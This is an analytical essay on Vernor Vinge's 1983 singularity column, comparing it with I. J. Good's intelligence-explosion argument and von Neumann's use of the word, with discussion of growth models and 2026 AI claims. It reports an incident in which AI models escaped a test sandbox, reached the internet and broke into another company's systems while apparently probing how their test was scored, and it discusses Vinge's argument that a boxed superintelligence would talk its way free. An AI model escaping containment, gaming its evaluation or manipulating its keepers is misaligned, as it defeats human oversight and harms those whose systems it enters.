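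*A Deepness in the Sky*, the prequel, takes place about 30,000 years earlier and entirely in the Slow Zone. Vinge gave it as an example of progress leveling off, because it is set thousands of years after hardware and software have stopped improving. He told Salon that it shows what the universe would be like if the technological optimists were wrong and computers could never pass a certain level. He added that most people believed they lived in such a universe. Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* describes the novel as more about the slowdown of technology since the 1970s than about the singularity, because it shows how institutions and individuals have to work for each advance.

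Readers of the earlier book know, though the characters do not, that progress has stopped because of where the characters live, and that the boundary of the Beyond is close by. At the end, the surviving travellers decide where to go next and, as the SF Encyclopedia points out, choose the wrong direction. The absence of greater minds therefore looks to the characters like the natural limit of engineering, though the reader knows it is an accident of geography.

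Even with greater minds kept out of the story, Vinge had trouble with ordinary extrapolation. The civilizations of *A Fire Upon the Deep* communicate through something much like Usenet, the discussion network of the 1980s. He justified this to Salon by supposing that faster-than-light links would be about as slow as the early internet. The World Wide Web appeared during the seven years he spent on the prequel, and he had to leave out anything like the internet because a civilization 30,000 years earlier could hardly have a better network than its successors.

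By 2005 other writers were dealing with the same problem. Vinge estimated in his talk that about half of modern interstellar adventure had superhuman or greatly altered human beings in its background, and noted that many authors mentioned the singularity only to explain why they could keep it partly offstage. His column had claimed only that realistic extrapolation was impossible. These books, including his own, mostly support that claim, because each depends on some device that its author chose for the sake of the plot. They would refute the column only if "impossible" meant that nobody could write a good interstellar story.

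A few writers tried to follow human characters through the change itself. Vinge called this nearly impossible, but named Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* as one of the most interesting attempts. He explained his doubts in an interview, *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010). A person who grew a million or a billion times bigger, he said, would resemble their old self about as much as an adult resembles the fertilized egg they came from. He compared a person's essence to a thimbleful of dark dye poured into a bathtub and then into ever larger amounts of water. A novelist who followed such a character faithfully would end up with the kind of mind that Campbell had said nobody could write.

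Vinge's own solution in *Rainbows End* (2006) was to set the novel before any singularity, in near-future San Diego, among people who wear their computers and see artificial images laid over the real world. One character, Rabbit, may be an artificial intelligence. Vinge shows only the animated figure that Rabbit presents to others and never settles what is behind it.

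## Does the black-hole comparison hold, and would the future really be beyond understanding?

Vinge kept the greatest minds out of sight in his novels because he believed no human author could describe them. He had already expressed this belief in the 1983 column with the image of the centre of a black hole.

### The centre of a black hole and its edge

The comparison looks like a slip. If Vinge meant only that nobody can see in, the event horizon was the better image.

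The centre of a black hole does fit the rest of Vinge's sentence, though, where he forecast that the world would pass "far beyond our understanding". A horizon prevents observation but not calculation, and physicists can use general relativity to work out what would happen to an astronaut who fell through one. The black hole in the middle of our galaxy has about four million times the mass of the Sun. If physicists treat it as non-rotating, they can calculate that she would reach the centre at most about a minute after crossing the horizon. The equations fail only at the centre, which makes it a better comparison than the horizon for a future we can't understand.

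Vinge also needed a barrier that works in one direction, and the horizon is one. Light from the stars still reaches the astronaut inside, but nobody outside can see her. In the same way, people or machines living after the transition could read everything written in 1983, while the readers of 1983 could learn nothing from them. If the black hole is very large, she would notice nothing unusual as she crossed the horizon.

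The physical comparison weakens Vinge's column in one respect, because a singularity belongs to a particular theory. Under Newton's law, the pull of gravity grows as 1/r², where r is the distance from the attracting mass, so if all the Earth's mass sat at a single point, the force there would be infinite. The real Earth's mass is spread through a ball, and at its centre the pulls from all sides cancel, so the force is zero. The infinity came from treating the mass as a single point. Similarly, some physicists expect a better theory to remove the singularity from black holes. If the comparison holds here too, Vinge's singularity is the point where our present ways of forecasting fail, and a better way might get past it.

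### Growth that becomes infinite, and growth that does not

Many people associate "singularity" with unlimited growth. The SF Encyclopedia defines a mathematical singularity as a point where a graph veers off towards infinity, and describes technology as similarly accelerating into unpredictable regions. Kelly, interviewing Vinge for *Wired*, also defined a singularity as the point where a function becomes infinite. Vinge replied that he used the name because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", which is a different idea from unlimited growth.

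Exponential growth stays finite at every time t, but growth under the equation dx/dt = x² does not. If x starts at 1, exponential growth (dx/dt = x) gives x = eᵗ. Under dx/dt = x², 1/x starts at 1 and falls by one unit per unit of time, so it reaches zero at t = 1, where x has no value.

| Time | x when x′ = x | x when x′ = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
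| 0.999 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.72 | No value |
| 10 | 22,026 | No value |

The exponential quantity doubles about every 0.69 units of time. Under x′ = x², the first doubling takes 0.5 units, the next 0.25 and the one after that 0.125, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit.

Any power above 1, not just 2, gives an infinite value at a finite time. The power changes only the date, which is t = 10 for x′ = x^1.1 and t = 100 for x′ = x^1.01. At t = 1, the second curve is only about half a per cent above the ordinary exponential. A forecaster with a short run of slightly noisy figures could not tell them apart, although the exponential never reaches infinity.

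Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on artificial intelligence, had illustrated the faster kind of growth with a story about computers. The story came up in September 1998, when Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's idea on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped that technology would transform human beings. Yudkowsky supposed that computers as clever as people take two years to double computing speed. The faster machines then do the same two years' worth of thinking in one year, the next generation does it in six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, adds up to four years, when computing power would become infinite.

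The economist Robin Hanson replied that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of computer hardware. He also did not think that doubling the number of people in computer research next year would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the story only as an introduction to feedback, and agreed that it was not plausible as an actual scenario. He still thought that once technology could improve intelligence, the feedback would be strong enough that progress would no longer follow the familiar human curve.

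Nothing in the world can grow to infinity, so an equation with an infinite answer must stop describing the world before it reaches that point. But a model can also break down without infinite growth. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge defined a mathematical singularity as a place where "some regularity property is lost" and added that nothing there has to become infinite. A simple example is the graph of |x|, the size of x without its sign. It is V-shaped, with a slope of –1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. At zero the height is 0, but the graph has no slope. Someone who knew only the left side and extended it in a straight line would get every point on the right side wrong.

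Vinge took from physics the idea of a place where the rules profoundly change and what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". His reading list for the talk included a paper by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette that fits a runaway growth equation to data on world population and economic indices. Vinge noted that they had come upon strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction".

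The column's comparison therefore depends on "singularity" meaning a point where a model breaks down. Infinite growth is unnecessary, and a hidden region is not enough, because every future is hidden from the people before it. Astronomers can predict next year's eclipses to the second, even though no signal from them reaches us, because their model still works. Vinge used this sense in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 paper, where he called the event a point at which "our old models must be discarded".

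### Could people understand greater minds?

Vinge usually argued for the breakdown by saying that people would be to the new minds what chimpanzees or goldfish are to people. On 7 September 1998, the programmer Hal Finney tested a harsher version of this analogy on the Extropians list, comparing people to insects.

Finney pointed out that insects probably have no understanding, so it makes more sense to ask whether an insect's built-in model of the world works on human beings, at the level of detail the insect needs, than whether the insect understands us. It often does. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, and this serves it well because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches live very well off human beings without knowing what a city is. Finney concluded that people might likewise be right about some simple aspects of the behaviour of far greater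 minds, even if they could not understand the thoughts behind it.

This counts against the claim that nothing at all can be known. But the butterfly's rule works because a person chasing it behaves like any other large animal. The rule doesn't cover things only people do, such as spraying insecticide or replacing a meadow with a car park, because nothing in the butterfly's ancestry prepared it for them. These are often the things that matter most to butterflies.

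Hanson attacked the analogy itself, arguing that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly about anything. Humans can, he said, because they have language, and they already have sciences of mind, logic and computation that apply to minds unlike their own. He expected that people could understand the general nature of a cleverer mind if someone explained it in enough detail. He also argued that there is no fixed limit on the complexity a group can handle, since groups already understand things that no single member does. Damien Sullivan made a related point on the list, saying he had heard that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747.

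The weak point in Hanson's argument is that an explanation could be too long for anyone to finish. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for sixty years would get through about 2.6 billion words. A longer explanation might be clear at every step, but no one could read all of it. Groups can share the work, but then each member understands only a part. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians know exactly what the theorem means and have good reason to believe it, though nobody works through every case by hand. In a world run by greater minds, people might understand much of what happens in the same way, grasping the results but not the full reasons for them.

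Vinge replied on 16 September, reducing his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome of continued technical progress and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that this left entirely open what the later world would be like, and that he enjoyed speculating about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Hanson gave up, writing that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge would not defend his more dramatic views on timing and speed.

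Hanson was unfair in one way, because Vinge did rank the possible outcomes by likelihood. He put a very sudden transition through networks of small processors first. He put no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Human minds extended by computers tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea of human society and its machines as a single organism. Vinge recalled an audience member at AAAI-82 who thought that this last kind of singularity had happened centuries ago. That recollection, written three years before the *Locus* interview, slightly supports his account of the 1982 conference.

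But Hanson was right that the claim had weakened. In 1983 Vinge wrote that the world would pass "far beyond our understanding", and in the mid-1990s he was still telling Kelly that the future past that point was completely unknowable. By 1998 he was calling it less understandable than before, and in 2005 less knowable. The milder claim is much easier to defend, but it no longer supports the column's conclusion that realistic extrapolation is impossible, because a forecaster who knows less can still know something.

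### Whether the barrier moves

Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, argued that the singularity would always lie in the future, because people would grow more intelligent as they approached it and become better able to imagine what came next. He compared it to the horizon, which moves back as a person moves forward. He also believed that some people in 1998 already found the internet as incomprehensible as others expected the singularity to be.

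On 19 September Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon, but he kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. First, people had crossed earlier technological horizons by adapting, but this change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee or a goldfish and a human. Second, he doubted that someone who went through the change would still be the same person afterward. As in the interview with Kelly, he compared the change to the growth of an embryo into a child. He added that if the processes in a distributed computer system ever had the power of a human mind, it would be hard to say where one self ended and another began.

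However, Vinge treated the chimpanzee and the goldfish as interchangeable, though they are very different cases. Chimpanzees that live among people learn their keepers' habits, recognise who is friendly and can bargain for food, while a goldfish learns at most when it will be fed. If people were in the chimpanzee's position, they would have lost control of the world but could still learn a good deal about the intelligences that controlled it.

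The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, there would be no reason to try to make the transition go well, because no one could tell which actions helped. In 2005 Vinge himself recommended public research into extending human intelligence, so that many people could benefit from it and keep up with events. That advice makes sense only if some effects of present choices remain predictable.

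### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

A game of chess shows which part of Vinge's claim holds. Suppose a club player faces a program rated 800 points above her on the Elo scale, the standard system for ranking chess players. Her expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is 1/(1 + 10^(800/400)), or 1/101, so she should expect about one point from a hundred games. Knowing only the two ratings, she can predict with great confidence that she will lose.

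She cannot predict the program's moves. If she could do so in every position, she could play those moves herself and be as strong as the program. The gap in skill that keeps her from predicting the moves also makes her confident about the result.

However, she can predict the result only because she knows what the program is trying to do. In one variant of chess, the first player to lose all their pieces wins. If she did not know which version the program was playing, she could not say whether it would end with a strong position or with no pieces at all. She could say only that it would probably win.

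The same applies to the world after greater minds arrive. If people know what those minds want, they can predict a good deal about the outcome but almost nothing about the steps leading to it. If they do not know, even the outcome is unclear. On Ramshackle Vampire's reading, Campbell's objection to Vinge's story about an amplified man was about motives, which matter most for prediction. Bostrom thought people could infer a superintelligence's motives from its builders' values, because one made without serious mistakes would share them. Prediction would then depend on the builders succeeding at a task that nobody had yet attempted.

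The column's claim about fiction holds up better than its claim about history. A historian might be content to know who won, but a novelist has to show how they won, which is the difficulty Campbell had raised.

### Yudkowsky's three meanings

In 2007 Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought about what "singularity" meant. LessWrong, the online forum he founded, summarises them and names one leading figure for each.

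| School | Leading name | Central claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and writer | Information technology improves exponentially, so people can project the curves and foresee what engineers will be able to build |
| Event Horizon | Vernor Vinge | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and people cannot imagine the progress that follows |
| Intelligence Explosion | I. J. Good | A mind that makes itself cleverer also gets better at making itself cleverer, which may lead to a sudden leap |

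Yudkowsky argued that Kurzweil's and Vinge's claims conflict, though people often hold both. Kurzweil predicts the singularity for 2045 by extending present trends, while Vinge holds that those trends stop being a guide once greater minds exist. A person can believe that the trends lead to such minds and are no guide afterwards, but cannot then use them to describe life in 2060.

The name "Event Horizon" moves Vinge's image from the centre of the black hole to its boundary, as Vinge also did in his interview with Orban. LessWrong gives his argument as the principle that forecasters must be at least as clever as whatever they are forecasting. The example of the club player shows that this is true of predicting moves but not results. The exponential curves of the Accelerating Change school contain no mathematical singularity, so the word fits that school least well, although Kurzweil did a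 great deal to make it famous.

### Was "soon" right?

In January 1983, almost forty-four years ago, Vinge wrote that people would "soon" create greater intelligences. A reader who took this to mean ten or twenty years was misled. The dates he gave later have not yet passed. In his 1993 paper he allowed until 2030, and he told Kelly that if his ideas were right, the singularity would happen within fifty years, or by about 2045.

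Whether people have already created such minds depends on what counts as greater. Computers have played chess better than any human since the late 1990s, but that is not generally regarded as the end of an era. The systems of 2026 are much broader. The American AI company Anthropic said in September that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company measured this itself, its models helped to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. In July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had got out of a restricted test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without human direction.

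Researchers still disagree about whether any of this amounts to greater-than-human general intelligence. They have no agreed scale for ranking a system that beats specialists at one task and does worse than a beginner at another. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) reports several researchers' view that current models still depend on objectives, computers and training methods that people provide. Antena 3's *Sam Altman, șeful OpenAI, spune că omenirea a intrat în „singularitatea”* cites an expert interviewed by *Fortune*, who argued that the models in the Hugging Face incident pursued one precise goal and showed no ability to set goals of their own.

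These objections are more about independence than intelligence. A mind could be far cleverer than its makers and still depend on them for electricity or for tasks. But the objections are relevant to Vinge's column, because he expected the whole world to change, and minds that only carry out assigned tasks would change it less.

The column also implies that people could test for the singularity without measuring intelligence, by asking whether they can still make sense of events. So far they can, so the singularity in the 1983 sense has not happened. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and reported in August that the models seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. The behaviour alarmed people, but the motive was easy to understand.

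### "We are in the singularity"

Several leaders of the AI industry now say that the singularity has arrived. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025, "near the singularity; unclear which side." In his essay "The Gentle Singularity", published that June, he wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon. On the *Relentless* podcast, in an episode dated 25 July 2026, he said that people were "now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk agreed within a week. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that Altman spoke days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face.

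According to Khaleej Times, Altman expects AI to gradually take over more and more research, programming and scientific work, with no single dramatic breakthrough. He did not claim that OpenAI had built a machine that improves itself without limit. Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, also distinguishes Altman's meaning from the sudden, uncontrolled break of science fiction. Altman described the change as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. An exponential curve has no mathematical singularity. Every stretch of it has the same shape as every other once the scale is adjusted, so no date on it is special.

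Others in the industry rejected the claim or drew a different lesson from the same events. Gameblog's *J'ai attendu ça toute ma vie* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as essentially invented, and that AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called the Hugging Face incident a wake-up call. Critics also pointed out that Altman has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. But Nvidia also profits from the AI boom, so a commercial motive does not explain everyone's choice of words.

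Altman's "event horizon" is a better metaphor than it may seem, since an astronaut could cross the horizon of a large black hole without noticing. Vinge made a similar point in the 2005 talk, when he allowed that even the beginning and end of a soft takeoff might be "a matter of debate". The arguments of July 2026 were about where those points lie.

Altman said on a podcast that he expected the transition to be "hugely positive" for the world. This is far from Vinge's 1983 column, in which the world after the transition is impenetrable. Someone who accepted Vinge's claim could hope for a positive outcome but would have no grounds for expecting one.

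## What does the essay add to Good's 1965 argument and to von Neumann's use of the word?

Two people had come close to Vinge's claim before him. The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957, spoke of a "singularity" in human history but did not link it to superhuman minds. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in print that machines cleverer than people would build machines cleverer still, without using the word "singularity".

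### Good's argument step by step

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) grew out of talks Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished the first draft in April 1963, almost twenty years before Vinge's column. The paper takes up more than fifty pages of *Advances in Computers*, a book series for specialists. The argument that made it famous fills one paragraph, and most of the paper is about how the brain stores meanings and recalls memories.

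Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." A program that beats everyone at chess does not qualify, and neither does a machine that only equals the best person at every task. Good argued that because designing machines is one of these intellectual activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which would in turn be better designers. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

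Good's argument is elegant but falls short of a proof, though James Barrat calls it a simple and elegant proof in a book extract on Gizmodo. Good compared the machine with any one person, and no one person designs a large computer. A machine could outthink every individual engineer and still do worse than the thousands who built it, with their factories, tools and tested designs. Its owners could probably close the gap by running many copies of it, but Good did not make that point in the paragraph.

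Each improvement might also be smaller than the last. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, and the machine it designs scores 110. If each later gain is 80 per cent of the one before, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, which add up to 50, so no machine ever scores above 150. When the ratio of each gain to the one before is constant, the scores rise without limit only if that ratio is at least 1, and Good gave no reason to expect that.

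Good may not have needed one. In a note to an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed. A run of gains that stopped at 150 could be an explosion in this sense if it took only a few months, but it would not guarantee that people were left "far behind".

A machine that could design a better one might refuse to. Good had read a science-fiction story in which a machine refused because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. His reply covers a machine that fears being replaced, but not one that has no interest in the work.

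The proviso about docility is the most awkward part, because Good expected the machine itself to explain how to control it. People who do not yet control the machine cannot simply trust its answer. They would have to check it themselves, as a mathematician can check a proof she could never have found. Anyone with enough patience can follow a proof line by line, but advice about how a cleverer mind will behave would be much harder to check.

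### From human intelligence to something greater

The passage from Vinge's column gives no reason why minds equal to ours should soon lead to greater ones. Good had tried to give one. The scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build it at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

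Good's 1962 essay gives a longer version of the argument. He wrote that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors have had human form for only a million of them. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers who managed that could probably reach the level of a baby at many times the expense, and a small further increase in cost would give them a baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

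This assumes that what took evolution longest will also take engineers longest. Good's examples count against that assumption. He mentioned that computers could already play draughts and prove elementary theorems, but no machine of the time could move around in the world like a lizard. The idea that the last step is small holds up better, because human brains differ little in size and construction, yet some belong to people as brilliant as Newton.

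Good also admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he considered it "odds on" that it did not. If it did, he thought the main hope of an explosion lay in specially bred men and women, who might then find a way to raise the ceiling for machines.

### How Good thought people would build it

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, made of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. He estimated that the human cerebral cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. Computer parts could run perhaps a million times faster than neurons, but the brain does vastly more things at once. He therefore thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at the same time.

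To connect so many units, he suggested giving each one a tiny short-range radio transmitter and receiver. Two units would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and more accurate tuning would make the connection stronger.

The machine would learn as a child does, through reward and punishment. Each connection would have a fixed set of possible strengths. When a connection helped to switch a unit on or off, its strength would have a small chance of rising one step, and when it had gone unused for some time, a small chance of falling one step. Good wanted these chances to be small because the machine would be useless if the strengths changed too quickly. He thought the network might pick up the meanings of words in this way, so he did not think engineers had to solve every problem about meaning first.

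Nobody has built a brain out of radios, as Good imagined, but the leading AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks that handle ordinary language, and their makers train them partly by reinforcement. Good therefore foresaw the method much better than the date. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in the 1965 paper he said it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

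### What Good expected it to do to the world

Good opened his paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote this during the Cold War and did not explain why, though he said later in the paper that such machines might solve social problems as well as create them. In autobiographical notes from 1998, which Barrat printed in *Our Final Invention*, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

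Good also suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes, who by one estimate had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a "millikeynes", or 100 million pounds, on building it. On these figures, the project would break even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

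But Good added that the sign of the value was uncertain, since the human race might become redundant, and this uncertainty invalidates the calculation. If a working machine were as likely to do a megakeynes of harm as a megakeynes of good, its expected value would be zero whatever the chance of success, and the money spent on it would be a loss.

The 1962 essay is more concrete about society. Good expected the machines to cause overpopulation by helping to eliminate disease, and unemployment by designing efficient low-grade robots. They would have to make useful political and economic suggestions to compensate for the trouble their existence caused. He wanted there eventually to be only one of these "oracles", under the control of the United Nations, so that rival machines could not come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would meet at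 a summit conference and decide to join together, which he called a possible route to world government.

That last forecast is optimistic and partly a joke. It assumes that two machines built by enemies would have compatible aims, though their builders would probably give them conflicting ones. Still, Good had thought about who would control the machines twenty years before Vinge's column, and Vinge does not raise the question in the passage from that column.

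### Von Neumann's "essential singularity"

The evidence for von Neumann's use of the word is one sentence in a memorial article by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these changes seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them" could not continue.

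Ulam was paraphrasing, so "singularity" may be Ulam's word rather than von Neumann's. Ulam (1957) told J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the institute in Princeton where von Neumann had worked, on 30 December 1957 that he had rushed the first draft to meet a deadline and had not yet corrected it. Von Neumann could not correct the report, because he had died exactly a year before the *Bulletin* received the article on 8 February 1958.

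Von Neumann and Ulam both knew the mathematical sense of "essential singularity", a point near which a function does not approach any one value. If they meant the phrase strictly, it would fit a future that nobody could predict. But the rest of Ulam's sentence supports a plainer reading, in which the present way of life cannot continue. Ulam did not write that the later world would be impossible to understand.

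In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman minds. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In a 2001 *Locus* interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that von Neumann had at least shared his view that the situation would become unknowable. This attributes slightly more to von Neumann than Ulam's sentence does.

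Other evidence suggests that Vinge was right about the difference. In his 1955 *Fortune* essay, "Can We Survive Technology?", von Neumann warned that technology was growing too powerful for a planet of fixed size. He discussed nuclear energy, automation and control of the climate, but not superhuman minds.

However, von Neumann also came close to Good's mechanism. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he argued that machines below a certain level of complexity can make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build machines more complicated and more capable than themselves. He was discussing how machines might reproduce, and did not connect this with the future of the human race. Ulam's sentence does not connect them either, so there is no evidence that he had the lectures in mind.

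### The three texts side by side

The table compares Ulam's sentence, Good's paper and the five sentences of Vinge's column that the dictionary quotes. The rest of the column may contain more.

| | Ulam on von Neumann, 1958 | Good, 1965 | Vinge, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the break | Ever faster progress in technology and changes in how people live | A machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity | Intelligences greater than our own, of no stated kind |
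| Mechanism | None beyond the acceleration itself | Machines design better machines | None in the passage |
| Date | None | Probably before 2001 | "Soon" |
| What people can know afterwards | Not discussed | Society will change "in an unimaginable way" | The world will be "far beyond our understanding" |
| Control | Not discussed | Possible if the machine is docile | Not discussed in the passage |
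| Readers | Mathematicians | Computer specialists | The general public |

Vinge's clearest addition in 1983 was to use "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Ulam reported that von Neumann had used the word for something that the whole course of technology seemed to be approaching. Vinge made it a single event with a definite cause, so people could in principle tell whether it had happened.

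Vinge's claim about the limits of prediction was less original. Good wrote in his conclusions that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way". In his introduction, he said that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and asked who he was to guess what principles they would use. In his 1962 essay, he did not try to work out how the machines would communicate with one another, because they would suggest the method themselves.

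Good made little of these remarks, though. Ignorance of the later machines suited his argument, because people had to design only the first one. He also went on to describe the world he called unimaginable, including its unemployment and summit conferences. Vinge made this limit on foresight his main subject and showed that it mattered to writers who earned a living by imagining the future.

The two men also differed on whether people could learn to understand the world after the change. Good wanted the machine to be fluent in ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it rapidly and it could later do the same for the instructor. He seems to have expected an ultraintelligent machine to be a good teacher. Vinge's phrase "far beyond our understanding" rules out such teaching. Good's expectation is reasonable if the machine's results are short enough for people to follow and the machine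 wants to explain them, but doubtful otherwise.

Vinge's passage leaves the means open, since it refers to "intelligences" where Good wrote of a machine, but Vinge doesn't say there that the means are unimportant. He addressed the point directly in 1993, when he listed four routes to superhuman intelligence and counted their number as a reason for confidence that it would come. Good also considered routes other than machines alone. Besides his specially bred geniuses, he expected people working very closely with machines to achieve the best intellectual feats until someone built an ultraintelligent machine. But he treated these as a stopgap and a fallback, while Vinge thought in 1993 that linking people to computers was probably the easier route.

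The passage is weaker without Good's mechanism, because repeated improvements could have explained how the gap between people and the new minds became so wide. By 1993 Vinge had a version of the mechanism. He wrote that progress would be much faster once greater minds were driving it, and that he saw no reason why this progress would not include making still cleverer minds in even less time.

Vinge's claim could be true even if Good's were false. If the gains shrank and the scores stopped at 150, Good's explosion would die out, but minds greater than ours would still exist, which would meet Vinge's condition for a singularity. Good could also be right and Vinge wrong, if a docile machine set off an explosion and explained each step so that the world stayed intelligible.

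### Vinge's verdict on Good

In 1993 Vinge quoted Good's paragraph and wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that people could no more use such a machine as a tool than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can use a person.

The criticism is fair to the paragraph Vinge quoted, where the word "docile" covers the whole problem of control in one clause, but less fair to Good's work as a whole. Elsewhere in the same paper, Good mentioned that the human race might become redundant. In a 1959 lecture for IBM, he had written that the outcome could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

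Vinge also overlooked, or chose not to print, the line in Good's paper closest to his own idea. He quoted Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built within the century and would be the last invention that man need make, and he ended the quotation there. In the original, the sentence continues with the intelligence explosion, and the next sentence is the one about transforming society "in an unimaginable way". Vinge may have wanted a short quotation, but readers of his paper could easily conclude that Good had not seen the limit on foresight.

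Vinge's strongest reply to Good came later in the 1993 paper, where he discussed the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to keep superhuman machines behind physical barriers or strict rules and use their results safely. Vinge described the proposal as Good's machine "with a dose of caution". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner, so that one day for the masters would be about 2,700 years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

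This bears on Good's proviso, because Good wanted the machine itself to tell us how to control it. Vinge's example assumes, though, that the prisoner wants to get out. Good had suggested in 1959 that builders should give machines the right aims to start with, but Vinge doubted that this would last either. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than machines without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous kind.

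Vinge described Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He called it a wonderful and paradoxical idea, though most of his friends didn't believe it, because it is hard to say what anyone gains by following it. A superior has no need to reward a weaker party for being kind to those weaker still.

### Did Vinge know Good's paper in 1983?

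Vinge probably did not know Good's paper when he wrote the 1983 essay. He told Blaschke that he discovered it after having the idea, and he told *Locus* that he tried to look at precursors in the essay he wrote after NASA invited him to speak in 1992 or 1993. The five sentences from the column contain none of Good's distinctive terms, such as "ultraintelligent", "explosion" or "last invention", but this is weak evidence because they are only a small part of the text.

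Vinge could have encountered the idea without reading Good. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec, whom he met at the 1982 conference, had written in a 1979 *Analog* article that he expected machines to match and then surpass human beings. *Analog* had printed several of Vinge's stories, but there is no evidence that he read the article.

Science fiction had the idea earlier. "The Last Evolution" (1932), by John W. Campbell, describes thinking machines that design successors greater than themselves. Campbell later rejected Vinge's story about an amplified human. Good himself found it curious that people so seldom discussed the intelligence explosion outside science fiction. A science-fiction writer of Vinge's generation could have come across the idea without reading Good's paper.

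Ulam's article is a slightly different case, because Vinge was a mathematician and the article appeared in a journal that mathematicians read. He could have seen the phrase there years earlier and forgotten where it came from. But "singularity" was a common term in mathematics, so he could just as easily have chosen it himself.

### Who was first?

The answer depends on whether the question is about the word, the idea or both. A quarter of a century before *Omni*, Ulam's article used "singularity" in print for a break in human history caused by technology. Smart (2001), in *What is the Singularity?*, an early history of the idea by a futurist, already divided the credit this way. He thought von Neumann might have been the first to use the word and Good the first to publish a clear account of the concept, and he credited Vinge with the sense of the word as a point where existing models of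 reality stop working.

Good was not the first to have the idea, either. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, begins the relevant part of his timeline with Turing, who said in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Good traced his claim about explosive progress to a book review he published that year. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates the concept to 1965, at least fourteen years too late.

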